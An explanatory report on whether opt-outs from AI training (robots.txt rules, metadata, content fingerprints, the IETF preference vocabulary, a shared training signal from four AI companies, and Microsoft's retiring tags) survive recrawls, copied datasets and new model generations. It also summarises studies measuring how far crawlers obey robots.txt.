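# Whether opt-outs from AI training survive recrawls and new model generations

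## How web data reaches a model, and where an opt-out can be lost

An opt-out from AI training is a stated refusal to have a work, a website or personal data used to train AI models. Some of these refusals have legal force in the European Union. The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data, unless the rightsholder has declared a *rights reservation* against it. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Most opt-outs are lines in robots.txt, a file in which a site's operator lists the paths that crawlers should not visit. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites in five Central European countries and found an opt-out on 45,837 of them, about 1.3%. In every country, robots.txt was the main mechanism for more than 93% of the opt-outs.

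Crawlers revisit pages, curators rebuild datasets, other groups copy those datasets, and developers train each new model from scratch or derive it from an older one. An opt-out *persists* if it still has an effect after these steps. It could lose that effect at nearly every step for ordinary technical reasons.

### From web page to model

A program called a crawler first collects web data by fetching pages and following the links in them. Many developers use pages that someone else's crawler collected, especially those of Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web repeatedly and publishes the results. The organisation that encounters an opt-out is then not the one that trains the model. Participants in a 2024 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, which considers the Internet's long-term design, treated this gap as perhaps their most significant problem (Nottingham and Krishnan,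 2026, *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*). Site operators can easily overlook it. Among the sites in Lawenda's survey that block AI crawlers by name, the share that also block Common Crawl's ranges from only 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. The rest may block OpenAI's crawler while their pages still enter an archive that any developer can download.

According to Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024), a WARC file contains the server's full response, including the headers, which are technical information sent ahead of the page. A WET file contains only the plain text of the page's body, so it omits any refusal the operator put in a header or an HTML tag, which can still be found in the WARC file. Neither version of the page includes a refusal made in robots.txt, which is a separate file.

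Web data goes through many rounds of selection between the archive and the model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one example. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl collections, partly by reusing text that an earlier project had extracted. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language removed 84.6% of these. Of the 38.7 billion that remained, 67% were exact duplicates. After these were removed, two further passes, for near-copies and repeated passages, reduced the total to 9.7 billion.

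Most of a raw web collection is material the crawler has already collected, either on an earlier visit to the same site or from a copy on another site. Removing exact copies shrank *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) reduced 786 million web texts from 26 crawls of the same German academic sites to 111 million, so the crawls had captured each text about seven times on average.

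Removing duplicates does little for a person who has opted out, and it can work against them. The Olmo developers kept the most recent document from each cluster of near-identical ones. If an opt-out removes the author's own page before that step, a copy on another site takes its place. The developers then repeated the documents they rated highest, so a single remaining copy can appear in training several times. A curator could instead drop a whole cluster whenever one document in it carries an opt-out. That requires a record of every address where the text appeared. Idahl and colleagues kept such a record for their collection, along with the dates.

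Training uses the selected documents to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. After that, no general method can isolate one document's contribution. Unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen data without full retraining, is still imperfect. Developers select data again for the next model, but much of it may be old. For example, the preprints in Olmo 3's training data came through two earlier datasets and stop at April 2023, and its Wikipedia text stops at March 2023. An author who opted out in 2024 would depend on *retroactive filtering*, which applies current opt-outs to data collected before they were made.

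Images take a longer route, which involves two separate visits. LAION-5B, a dataset behind many image generators, is a table of 5.8 billion rows, each with the address of an image and a caption. LAION's *Questions, answered* says the organisation discarded the pictures after analysing them, so researchers must download them again. A crawler first reads the web page and records the link. Later, perhaps years later, a developer's software goes directly to the server that holds the image. *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*, by Spawning, a company that runs an opt-out registry, points out that this software would not usually read robots.txt, that the table has no column for the page where the link appeared, and that the link may by then lead to a different picture.

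LAION recommends downloading images with Beaumont's *img2dataset* (2021). By default, the tool skips any image whose server sends a "noai" header, but a user can turn that off with one setting. It also shrinks each image to 256 by 256 pixels and saves it as a new JPG file, so any information the maker embedded in the original file is lost unless the software copies it.

### One photograph on 21 sites

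Suppose a photographer posts a portrait on her own site and other people copy it to 20 other sites. The effect of her opt-out depends on what she attaches it to.

A *location-based opt-out* attaches to a web address or domain. The rule she adds to her robots.txt file covers one of the 21 sites. She can't set rules for the other 20 because she doesn't control their domains. This is much less of a limitation for text that a publisher puts on its own site, and Keller (2024), in *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers*, regards location-based opt-outs as especially suitable for such text.

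A *file-based opt-out* is a refusal written into a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the picture. It stays in every exact copy of the file, but the photographer has to add it before the copying starts. Many sites strip metadata to make files smaller or to protect their users' privacy. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* reports a test in which X and Pinterest both removed a common form of provenance metadata, which records a file's origin. The photographer's refusal might therefore reach all 21 sites or only her own, and she has no easy way to find out.

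With a *work-based opt-out*, she opts the photograph out of training wherever a copy appears. Honoring this requires recognizing that two files show the same photograph, and the usual tools for doing so vary greatly in which differences between files they tolerate.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code computed from a file that changes completely if one bit of the file changes. The widely used SHA-256 function turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello", which differs by one bit, into a code that begins 185f8db3. Hashes can therefore identify exact copies of a picture but not a resized version. According to the instructions for *img2dataset*, some images fail a hash check only because a website has changed them slightly. Documents have the same problem. Idahl and colleagues extracted text from 13 million PDF files, no two of them identical byte for byte, and found that 2.4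 million repeated the text of another.

A *perceptual fingerprint* is a short code computed from a picture's content that stays similar when someone resizes, compresses or lightly edits the picture. In a toy version, the photograph is divided into four squares with average brightness 200, 180, 60 and 40, so the overall average is 120. Each square above that average becomes a 1 and each square below it becomes a 0, which gives the fingerprint 1100. Compression might shift the values to 198, 183, 58 and 43, which still gives 1100. A crop that leaves 180, 60, 40 and 30 gives 1000, which differs by one digit. Practical systems use longer codes and count two pictures as the same when few enough digits differ. Allowing more digits to differ catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures.

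Suppose the matching software recognises each of the 20 copies independently with probability 0.9. The probability that it excludes all of them is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, and on average it misses two. To have a 95% chance of excluding all 20, it would need to recognise each copy with probability 0.997. Even one missed copy matters, because a curator who removes duplicates would have kept only one anyway. The dataset then contains the photograph just as it would have if she had never refused.

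Independence is a strong assumption. If most of the copies come from a single cropped version, the software will tend to catch or miss them together. In the extreme case, where it catches either all 20 or none, the chance of full exclusion is 90%. The true figure for a given photograph probably lies between that and the figure under independence.

A *person-based opt-out* is a refusal or erasure request covering data about one individual, in this case the man in the portrait. In principle it would cover the copies on all 21 sites and every other picture of him, but not a photograph of a mountain. The difficulty is finding him in the dataset. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, explains that under EU data protection law, a dataset holder that has no need to identify people, and can show that it is unable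 to, may tell him that it cannot identify him. He may then supply something to search with, such as a picture or a username.

### Why deletion needs a record

Suppose a dataset holder agrees to remove the portrait and deletes every trace of it. At the next crawl, the software finds one of the copies and can't distinguish it from a photograph that is new to the collection, because nothing remains to compare it with. Duplicate removal only catches copies of pictures the holder still has.

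Direct marketers faced this problem long before AI developers did. The ICO's *Using marketing lists*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, tells firms that they "must not simply delete their details altogether" when someone opts out, because the firm may later buy a list containing the same details. The remedy is a *suppression list*, a record of what to exclude that the holder checks whenever new data arrives. For example, a firm that deletes ana@example.com from its customer file adds the address to a do-not-contact list and screens every purchased list against it. The portrait's entry would contain its fingerprint and the date of the refusal.

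A company that is asked to forget someone must still keep some record of them. The ICO's *Right to object* limits this record to just enough information to respect the person's preference. CNIL suggests that developers who scrape the web could use similar "rejection lists" to avoid collecting the data in the first place.

### Four kinds of persistence

An opt-out can hold in one respect and fail in another. Persistence *over time* means that it still works when a crawler returns to the same site. The photographer's robots.txt rule may keep working for years if she keeps the domain and crawlers respect the file, but she has to write it again if she moves to a new site. The 12% figure measures persistence *across copies*.

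Persistence *across dataset holders* means that a refusal made to one holder also takes effect with those who obtained the data from it. If a curator removes the portrait, every group that downloaded the dataset earlier still has the entry. For personal data, EU law requires the holder to notify recipients of an erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL also considers it good practice for a dataset's licence to require re-users to pass on the effects of such requests.

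Persistence *across model generations* means that an opt-out applies to the developer's next model. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that an opt-out has no effect once a model has ingested the work. That is broadly right for that model, but the developer can still leave the work out of a later model trained from scratch. A model derived from the old one starts with the old parameters, even if the new dataset omits the work. Keller concludes that every model has a cut-off date after which new refusals no longer affect it, and recommends that developers publish the date and set it as close as possible to the start of training.

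An opt-out can be lost over repeated rebuilds even if each rebuild is likely to honour it. If a curator has a 0.95 probability of applying the suppression list in each of ten independent rebuilds, the probability of applying it every time is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, at least one version of the dataset contains the portrait, and a model trained on that version is still influenced by the portrait even if the next rebuild leaves it out. Independence is a fair approximation if staff have to remember the step each time. If the check is built into the software, one correct set-up covers all ten rebuilds and the probability is closer to 95%.

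### Four questions to ask of any opt-out

These differences come down to four questions about a given system:

1. What does the record contain? An address, a note inside a file, a fingerprint and a person's name each reach a different set of copies.
2. Who keeps it? This may be someone other than the person who objects. On the Czech sites in Lawenda's survey, default settings of web platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of the opt-outs, and a company that sets a default can also change it.
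3. When does anyone check it? The datadiligence package from Spawning can check a list of links before download, the server's response during download, and a file already in storage. A check at the time of the crawl alone misses every refusal that people make afterwards.
4. What happens to copies and models that already exist?

The photographer's robots.txt rule lists a path and the names of crawlers. The operator of her site keeps this record, and crawlers check it when they visit. The rule does not change existing copies or models.

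## Robots.txt and the shared training signal of October 2026

Robots.txt dates from 1994, when site owners mainly wanted to stop crawlers from overloading their servers. It remained an informal custom until September 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the Internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309, the Robots Exclusion Protocol. The protocol governs how crawlers fetch pages. In October 2026, Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Illyes* that Gary Illyes of Google, a co-author of the RFC, was still telling site owners that it does not cover what happens to a page afterwards. About a week later, Google and three other companies backed a way to add instructions about later use to robots.txt.

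### How a crawler reads the file

Each host has its own robots.txt, so a file at example.com does not cover pictures stored at images.example.com. Suppose the photographer publishes this one:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

A crawler first looks for the group that lists its own name. If there is none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, and if that is missing too, it may fetch everything. GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, finds its name here, so it follows that group and ignores the asterisk group. If the photographer had written only "Disallow: /portraits/" under GPTBot's name, she would have accidentally opened her drafts folder to it, even though the asterisk group blocks that folder.

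The crawler then compares the address with the paths in its group and follows the rule with the longest matching path. Both of GPTBot's rules match /press/ana.jpg, but "/press/" has seven characters and "/" has one, so GPTBot may fetch the picture. Only "/" matches /portraits/ana.jpg, so GPTBot must not fetch that picture. If a matching allow rule and disallow rule are equally long, the crawler follows the allow rule.

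Crawlers may save a copy of robots.txt and reuse it, normally for no more than 24 hours, so a new refusal can take a day to have any effect. Caching also explains why few of their requests are for the file. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publisher properties, and that only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 per property per day, when one a day per crawler per host would be enough. The percentage is therefore weak evidence of whether the crawlers obey the file.

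### When the file disappears or the site changes hands

What a crawler may do also depends on how the server responds when it asks for robots.txt:

| Server's response | What the crawler may fetch under RFC 9309 |
|---|---|
| The file | Whatever the rules allow |
| An error such as "404 not found" (codes 400 to 499) | Everything |
| A server failure (codes 500 to 599) or no connection | Nothing |
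| The same failure for a long period, such as 30 days | Everything, or whatever the last saved copy allows |

So if a web designer rebuilds the site and forgets to copy robots.txt, all the photographer's refusals lapse, usually within a day. A server crash instead closes the whole site to crawlers for a while.

If her site goes offline for good, crawlers can no longer fetch her pages, but several datasets may still contain older copies. RFC 9309 has no rule for those copies. A developer who wants to apply current refusals to an old dataset would request robots.txt from her domain and get no response. If the developer applied the RFC's crawling rules to the dataset, her site would count as open after about a month, even if she had refused training for years. The developer could instead use the last version of the file, but only if someone had saved it.

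A change of owner causes a different error. Suppose the photographer lets her domain expire and a casino buys it. The casino's robots.txt now covers every address on the domain, including the portrait's old address. If the new file contains no restrictions, a developer who checks it will conclude that the portrait is available for training. The opposite error can occur when a new owner blocks AI crawlers from a domain whose previous owner had no objection. The file applies to a server and doesn't reliably show who wrote the rules or who made the work. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to save a dated copy of robots.txt with each page.

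### Google-Extended

Google-Extended is a label, introduced by Google in 2023, that operators can put in a user-agent line to control what Google does with their pages. No crawler uses that name, and Google's ordinary crawlers keep fetching the pages. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), the label now covers the training of Google's Gemini models and *grounding*, which means giving a model web content to draw on while it answers a question.

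The Google-Extended opt-out is written to persist across model generations. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Is The New Google Crawler To Block Bard Or Google AI* quotes Google's original description, which covered its Bard chatbot and Vertex AI service, "including future generations of models that power those products". Google has since renamed Bard to Gemini, and site operators did not have to write a new rule.

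The weakness of Google-Extended is that Google still has the pages, because it needs them for search. A crawler that obeys an ordinary disallow rule never gets the page from that site. Google-Extended works only if Google checks it each time it assembles training data, and outsiders can't see whether it does. It also has no effect on other companies or on the AI features in Google's search results. PPC Land reported that Google began testing a separate control for those features in June 2026, after the UK's competition regulator required one.

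### The IETF's vocabulary for AI preferences

Most AI companies have their own crawler names, so a site operator who wants to refuse them all has to maintain a list of those names. The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in early 2025 to develop a more general approach. Nottingham and Krishnan, who wrote the report on the 2024 workshop, chair the group. It is designing a vocabulary of preferences, ways to attach them to content and a way to reconcile conflicting preferences.

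The group's charter, on the IETF page *AI Preferences (aipref)*, rules out work on enforcement, registries of preferences and auditing of AI training. These exclusions kept the task manageable, but they leave out much of what an opt-out needs to last. A registry could preserve the photographer's refusal after her site closes, and an audit could show whether a developer had applied it.

The vocabulary expresses preferences about particular uses of a file rather than about AI in general. According to an IETF update, refusing "AI" would be like refusing the programming language Python, since search engines use AI at many stages. In August 2026 the draft had two categories, search and AI training. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defined AI training, labelled "train-ai", as using a file to modify the parameters of a model that generates synthetic content.

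Each category is allowed, disallowed or unknown. If the photographer writes "train-ai=n", training is disallowed and search remains unknown. Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should do when a preference is unknown. An accompanying draft, IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), puts these statements in robots.txt on a new kind of line, such as "Content-Usage: /portraits/ train-ai=n".

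If a developer finds conflicting statements about the same file and has no other way to resolve the conflict, the most restrictive one applies. For example, if robots.txt contains "train-ai=n" and the page's header contains "train-ai=y", training is disallowed. This is the reverse of RFC 9309, in which an allow rule takes precedence in a tie. The draft's rule could help with the portrait on 21 sites. If a developer recognised all 21 copies as one picture and pooled the statements attached to them, the photographer's single refusal would cover the other 20. However, the draft does not require anyone to look for other copies.

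The format is also easy to get wrong. Labels are case-sensitive, so "Train-AI=n" leaves the preference unknown. If a label appears twice in a statement, only the last value counts, so "train-ai=n, train-ai=y" permits training. The operator gets no error message in either case.

Even a correctly stated preference is not binding by itself. Keller and Thomson write that the specification does not "ensure that preferences are followed" and that recipients can choose whether to follow them. Some laws may remove that choice, and the draft does not change those laws.

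The group has had trouble agreeing on even this much. Open Future (2026), a policy organisation, describes a 2025 meeting in London where the chairs thought there was reasonable consensus. Participants still disagreed about a category covering a trained system's use of content. Some thought it was so broad that it could affect users' rights under copyright exceptions. A last call that year, the final round of comments before a draft leaves a working group, ended without agreement. The August 2026 draft carries a warning that nothing in it reflects the group's consensus.

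In September, Keller and Thomson added a third category, "ai-use", for content that a model draws on but the user did not supply. They also added a disputed section that would require developers who distribute a model to pass on the preferences attached to its training data. Suppose a site allows search but refuses AI training. Under the draft, a search company may still train a model on the site's pages if it uses the model only for search. If the company later gives that model to another developer, who turns it into a chatbot, that use breaks the condition, and the second developer may not know the condition existed. The disputed section would require the search company to pass the condition on. It is the only part of the vocabulary draft that deals with preferences after training, and the group has not decided whether to keep it.

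### Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing

Other organisations have developed their own formats. In September 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, launched Content Signals, which also appeared as an IETF draft, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025). A typical line is "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no". The meaning is similar to that of the working group's vocabulary, but the label is "ai-train" instead of "train-ai", so software written for one format will miss a refusal in the other.

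A group of publishers and technology companies launched Really Simple Licensing the same month. It adds a line to robots.txt linking to a file of licence terms, which may require payment or attribution. It suits a publisher that would accept AI training at the right price. Both Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing still keep the record on the publisher's server, where it can disappear along with the site.

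Both formats, like the working group's Content-Usage line, also work only if crawlers are updated to read a new kind of instruction. Google's robots.txt software discards any line it does not recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*).

### One line for four companies

Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, avoids this problem in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft he submitted to the IETF on 30 October 2026. He leaves the grammar of robots.txt as it is and puts a purpose where the name of a crawler would normally go. The draft's own example opts a whole site out of AI training except for its press kit:

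```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The longest-match rule still applies, so "/press-kit/" overrides "/". Software that doesn't recognize the name skips the group, as it would for any unfamiliar crawler. Kessler (2026) explains in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that some programs match crawler names loosely, but the double underscore makes an accidental match unlikely.

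The group controls only how content is used, so a training crawler can follow it and still download every page. An operator who wants to prevent that must also block the crawler by name. An asterisk group never counts as a training preference under Kelley's draft, so a site that has blocked all crawlers for ten years has not expressed one. No robots.txt file that existed when he submitted the draft expressed one either. The opt-outs Lawenda counted in Central Europe still apply to the crawlers they name, but none carries over to the new signal.

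Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the day Kelley submitted the draft, and he wrote to the working group's mailing list that Anthropic had begun implementing it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) listed the companies' dates. No company had said by then that its support was live.

| Company | When it will honour the signal | What it does with its own controls |
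|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Adds a separate preference for grounding and retires two older tags |
| Google | Early 2027 | Treats the signal as a refusal under Google-Extended, unless the file mentions Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Keeps its existing crawler rules |
| Anthropic | No date | No change announced |

Meta has made no commitment, although a spokesman said that it supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

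The same three lines will have different effects at different companies. At Google, they also remove a site from grounded answers in the Gemini app, because Google-Extended controls both training and grounding. An operator can restore grounding by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but that would apparently permit training too. Some operators may therefore withdraw their opt-out to win back readers. For OpenAI, Sasson notes that neither the announcement nor the crawler documentation explains which rule takes precedence if the shared signal conflicts with a GPTBot rule.

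Microsoft will let a tag on a single page override robots.txt. If the file refuses training but the page's tag allows it, Microsoft will treat the page as available, whereas the working group's default method would treat it as refused. A permissive tag added to a site's page template by mistake could therefore undo a site-wide refusal at Microsoft.

### Pages the companies already hold

OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* does not mention pages already collected or models already trained. The company promises another update when it implements the signal. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes at length from a post by Google's John Mueller. The quoted passages explain how Google plans to interpret the new group but include no promise about older data. Microsoft will apply the new preferences "as it crawls", which suggests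 that a page's status changes only when the crawler returns. Kelley's message, as Rijo reports it, covers only the start of Anthropic's work.

These gaps matter to someone who opts out late. Suppose OpenAI's crawler copied the photographer's site in 2025 and she adds the new group in March 2027. If OpenAI builds its next dataset from stored pages without checking them again, the group has no effect on the 2025 copy. If OpenAI drops a stored page when it revisits the page and finds a refusal, the opt-out applies to the pages it revisits. The photographer would get the most protection if OpenAI checked the current robots.txt of every site in its archive before each training run.

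That check would take fairly little work, since one small file covers every page on a host. It would still produce wrong results for domains that have closed or changed hands. None of the four companies commits to it in their statements, as far as OpenAI, Schwartz and Rijo describe them.

### The case for one signal, and the objections

The companies mainly argue that operators will no longer have to track every provider's crawler. That would make opt-outs last longer. A list of crawler names becomes outdated as soon as a company launches a new crawler, and the operator may not notice for months. A group that names a purpose applies to every participating company, including any that joins later. Google also argues that wide adoption will lead to a more durable standard, and that the proposal responds to requests from publishers, civil society and regulators. It adds that the proposal fits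 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which recognises robots.txt as a way to express preferences.

In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) accepts that a single training preference would be useful but thinks the announcements left out important context. Cooper directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. She points out that anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, that people submit more than 1,000 a year, and that Kelley's draft has no formal standing. The working group had already adopted two other drafts, one with a similar mechanism. Cooper thinks the four companies could still make Kelley's draft the de facto standard by using it. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, told the trade publication Digiday that backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis"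 of the standards process.

This objection has some merit, but it is mostly about who controls the format. A signal that four large developers read is more useful to an operator than a better-designed one that nobody reads. The risk is that operators will have to rewrite their refusals later if the IETF adopts different wording and the companies switch to it.

Cooper's other main criticism is that the signal covers only training. Google and Microsoft together have almost the entire web search market, and she argues that they could have offered sites a simple way to allow search while refusing training. She adds that the industry's attention has moved from training to inference, when a model uses content to answer a question. A site that uses the new signal keeps its place in ordinary Google and Bing results, so the omission does little harm to the training opt-out. But the signal gives the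 site no common way to refuse AI-written answers, which may be the larger threat to its income.

Springer also objects that the draft, as he reads it, treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has the same default, but the draft still leaves the work of opting out to publishers.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, called the signal "window dressing". He noted that the companies have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl. This is probably the most serious objection for anyone who wants an opt-out to last, because a developer who uses Common Crawl's pages would have to look up each site's preference separately. Bannister still thought the signal was worth having, as "one other arrow" among the many that publishers need.

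### How Microsoft's older opt-out will lapse

An opt-out can expire when a company changes the signal it recognizes, as Microsoft plans to do. In 2023 Microsoft told publishers they could limit its AI use of a page with the NoArchive and NoCache tags, which search engines had long used to control stored copies. After 1 March 2027, Microsoft will no longer treat either tag as a preference about training or grounding.

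Schwartz (2026) reports in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* that sites still using the old tags on 15 December 2026 can record a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools, Microsoft's service for site owners. Microsoft begins honouring the new preferences on 1 February 2027, and the temporary ones expire on 30 September.

If a publisher put NoArchive on 10,000 articles in 2023 and does nothing more, all 10,000 refusals lapse on 1 March. Microsoft will then treat the articles as available for grounding until it recrawls them and finds a new preference. If the publisher adds the right tags a week late, each article stays available until Microsoft's crawler returns to it, so old articles that the crawler seldom visits could stay available longest.

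A publisher that acts early can also lose protection. Suppose a publisher with 10,000 articles converts 500 to the new grounding tag in February and plans to convert the rest later. According to Sasson, once Microsoft detects a new preference of either kind anywhere on a site, it disregards all the old tags there. The other 9,500 articles then lose their protection weeks before the deadline. By the same rule, adding Kelley's three lines to robots.txt would refuse training across the publisher's whole site but apparently cancel the grounding refusals in its old tags. The safest course is to record the temporary preference first and then convert every page before the end of September.

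The temporary preference covers only grounding, so the publisher must restate its refusal of training separately. The NoArchive tags it wrote in 2023 will remain unchanged in all 10,000 articles, but Microsoft decides how to interpret them.

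## Whether crawlers obey the signals

A refusal in robots.txt works only if a crawler reads the file and the crawler's operator chooses to follow it. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), written for a European Commission consultation, lists "No respect for existing tools (e.g. robots.txt)" among the problems with opt-outs, but measured compliance varies by type of crawler. The best-known training crawlers mostly obeyed when researchers closed a whole site to them. Crawlers that fetch a page to answer a user's question obeyed in some tests and not in others. Scrapers that don't identify themselves are much harder to measure, and the few that researchers could detect ignored the file almost entirely.

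### What a server log can show

A web server logs the time and path of each request, along with the visitor's network address and the name the visitor gave. Suppose the photographer closes /portraits/ to GPTBot on 1 March. Crawlers may reuse a saved robots.txt for a day, so she ignores requests before 2 March. A request for /portraits/ana.jpg on 5 March under the name GPTBot may be a violation, but any scraper can give that name, so she still has to check that the network address is one OpenAI publishes for its crawlers. Some companies don't publish such a list.

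Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, used a rougher check. If more than 90% of the requests under a crawler's name came from one network, they treated the rest as probable forgeries. They found probable forgeries for 18 crawlers, but only a few for most of them. For Googlebot, they flagged 33 of 9,103 requests. The university hosting the sites already filtered out some impostors, so forgery may be more common elsewhere.

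The server log can't show whether a visitor that looks like Chrome is a person, or whether whoever receives a page deletes it, sells it or trains a model on it. It also can't show whether developers obey signals about use, such as Google-Extended and the shared training signal of October 2026. These signals let crawlers fetch the page, so a developer that honours the refusal and one that ignores it leave identical log entries.

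### Training crawlers

Kim and colleagues logged 3.9 million requests to 36 university websites between 12 February and 29 March 2025. On one busy site, they also put up a stricter robots.txt every two weeks. The last version barred all but eight crawlers, mostly from search engines, from the whole site. They calculated the share of each crawler's requests that complied. When a crawler was barred from the whole site, only its requests for robots.txt counted as compliant.

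| Crawler | Purpose | Requests that complied with a full refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | 100% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | 3% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Answering a user | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | AI search | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | AI search | 4% |
| Headless Chrome, a browser run by software | Undeclared | 1% |

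Training crawlers as a group scored 77%. This score is hard to interpret because a crawler that requests robots.txt 90 times and then fetches 10 forbidden pages would score 90%, even if those 10 pages were the entire site.

GPTBot complied much less often with a partial refusal. When the file allowed one folder and disallowed the rest, only 31% of its requests complied. It may have been using an older saved copy of the file, but Kim and colleagues did not investigate caching.

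In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) set up two small websites that disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt and monitored them from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider read robots.txt but fetched the pages anyway, and ChatGPT-User visited once without requesting the file. Applebot obeyed here but scored 4% in the university test, and neither study explains the difference.

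The two studies agree on GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Bytespider, which is fairly strong evidence about how those three behaved at the time. But both studies covered only a handful of sites and ended in March 2025, so they are weak evidence about how training crawlers behave in late 2026.

A crawler that obeys robots.txt may still be slow to detect a new refusal. Kim and colleagues measured how often crawlers rechecked the file on three other university sites. Fewer than 40% of the crawlers serving AI assistants and AI search requested it at least once a week.

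### Crawlers that fetch a page for a user

Companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a person asks an assistant to read a page. Liu and colleagues found that Meta and Perplexity exempted their user-triggered crawlers from robots.txt, while OpenAI said that its own, ChatGPT-User, obeyed the file.

Tests of whether ChatGPT-User obeys robots.txt have produced conflicting results. In the university experiment, it complied fully when robots.txt closed the whole site, but only 13% of its requests complied when the file left one folder open. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to open pages on a site that robots.txt closed to it, and it read the file and stopped. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025), who also used their own server, found that ChatGPT-User opened addresses that robots.txt disallowed. OpenAI may have changed the crawler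 between the tests, or the crawler may behave differently from site to site.

Smaller operators did far worse. Liu and colleagues identified 23 outside crawlers that fetch pages for apps in ChatGPT's store. Only one read and obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never requested it. A user could therefore use an app to get a page that ChatGPT's own crawler would have refused to fetch because of robots.txt. These crawlers aren't meant to collect training data, but Liu and colleagues point out that a page they fetch can end up in training data if the company trains on its users' conversations.

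The longest series of figures comes from TollBit, which sells publishers a paywall for bots and so benefits if publishers stop trusting robots.txt. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13% of AI bot requests bypassed the file in the second quarter of 2025, about four times an earlier figure. The share was 30% by the fourth quarter, according to Digiday.

Part of that rise comes from a change in the kind of traffic. TollBit found that training crawls fell by about 15% between those two quarters, while visits to retrieve pages for answers rose by about 33%, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. Even if retrieval crawlers had committed every violation, that shift alone would have raised the figure from 13% to at most about 20%. The rest of the increase must have another cause, such as worse behaviour, more refusals or a different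 mix of sites.

TollBit's figure for the first half of 2026 is lower (PPC Land, *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*, 2026). But it covers only crawlers that fetch individual pages from European sites, so it doesn't show that compliance has improved.

### Undeclared scrapers and the Perplexity dispute

The 1% score for headless Chrome is the closest thing to a compliance rate for undeclared scrapers, but it covers only those that left the word "headless" in their user-agent string. A scraper that copies an ordinary browser's string looks like a human reader in server logs, so no log-based study can reliably measure how often such scrapers comply.

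In the best-known accusation of this kind, Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking AI crawlers and charging them for access, said in August 2025 that Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the charge was that Perplexity did this under undeclared names and from a changing set of networks. Perplexity denied it, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service, for Perplexity's own. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user acts on that person's behalf and is not a crawler in the usual sense.

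The first argument raises a question of fact that outsiders can't settle without both companies' records, and a later experiment offers only indirect evidence. The second is about what robots.txt should cover, and it would not justify using a false name.

### Following a page after it leaves the server

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace pages after a crawler has taken them. The researchers built 20 websites about invented people and companies, and gave each visitor a different version of the details. For example, a site might list Alice's hometown as New York for Googlebot and Los Angeles for another visitor. If a chatbot later answers "New York", the page probably reached it through Google's crawler. To make that link, the researchers required at least two matching details. Each came from a pool of at least 1,000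 possibilities, so the chance of a given pair matching by accident was about one in a million.

Researchers questioned 22 chatbots in March and April 2026 and got usable answers from 18. Six of these repeated details that the sites had given only to visitors posing as ordinary browsers. Ten repeated details given to search engine crawlers, in many cases run by a company other than the chatbot's developer. Claude's answers, for instance, contained details served to Brave's search crawler, so a site that blocked only Anthropic's crawlers could still have appeared in them.

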